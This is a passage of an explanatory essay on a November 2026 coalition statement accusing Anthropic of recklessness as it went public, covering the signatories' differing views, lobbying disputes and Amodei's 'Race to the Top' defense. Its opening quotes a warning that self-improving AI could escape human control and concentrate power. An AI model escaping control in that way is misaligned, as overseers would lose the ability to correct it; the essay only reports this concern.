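On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an unusual alliance criticized the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. They say Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, although the company has weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

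The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the center joined "a rare coalition", but *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the center's own newsletter, says the center led the effort and reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The table shows how much some of the signatories differ.

| Signatory | Position |
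|---|---|
| Nate Soares | President of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction for decades |
| Joep Meindertsma | Founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development |
| Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos") | Founder of the accelerationist movement e/acc |
| Thomas Wolf | Co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models |
| Rumman Chowdhury | AI ethicist and founder of Humane Intelligence |
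| Émile Torres | Philosopher who campaigns against longtermism and related ideas |

No law on the pace of AI could please both Meindertsma and Verdon, and the signatories do not propose one. They only ask people to "reject" Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", without agreeing on a remedy.

The word "safe" probably also helped. Someone who fears extinction may think that no company racing to build superintelligence can be safe, while an accelerationist is more likely to object to one company's dominance or to what looks like hypocrisy. The statement mentions both lost control and concentrated power, so each can find a reason to sign. The vague wording did not hide their disagreements. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Constantin that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (*'Not a safe AI company'*, 2026).

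The signatories and Sacks both accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that serve itself, but for nearly opposite reasons. Sacks thinks the rules would be too burdensome for its smaller competitors. The center says Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, and the anger over the leaked draft in October was about rules that were too weak. Both complaints could be true if they apply to different proposals or to different parts of one bill.

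Amodei's November essay defends the strategy that the signatories attack. He argues that a careful company at the front can pull others towards better practices, because they compete for the same staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He and his critics therefore agree that Anthropic speeds up AI development, but disagree about whether its example does enough good to make up for that.

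The statement united safety and ethics advocates less than its range of signatories suggests. Chowdhury and Torres signed, but the names displayed on its website do not include Gebru, Emily Bender or Margaret Mitchell, three of the best-known critics of the 2023 pause letter. Gebru's institute had joined the more specific campaign to protect state laws from the ban.
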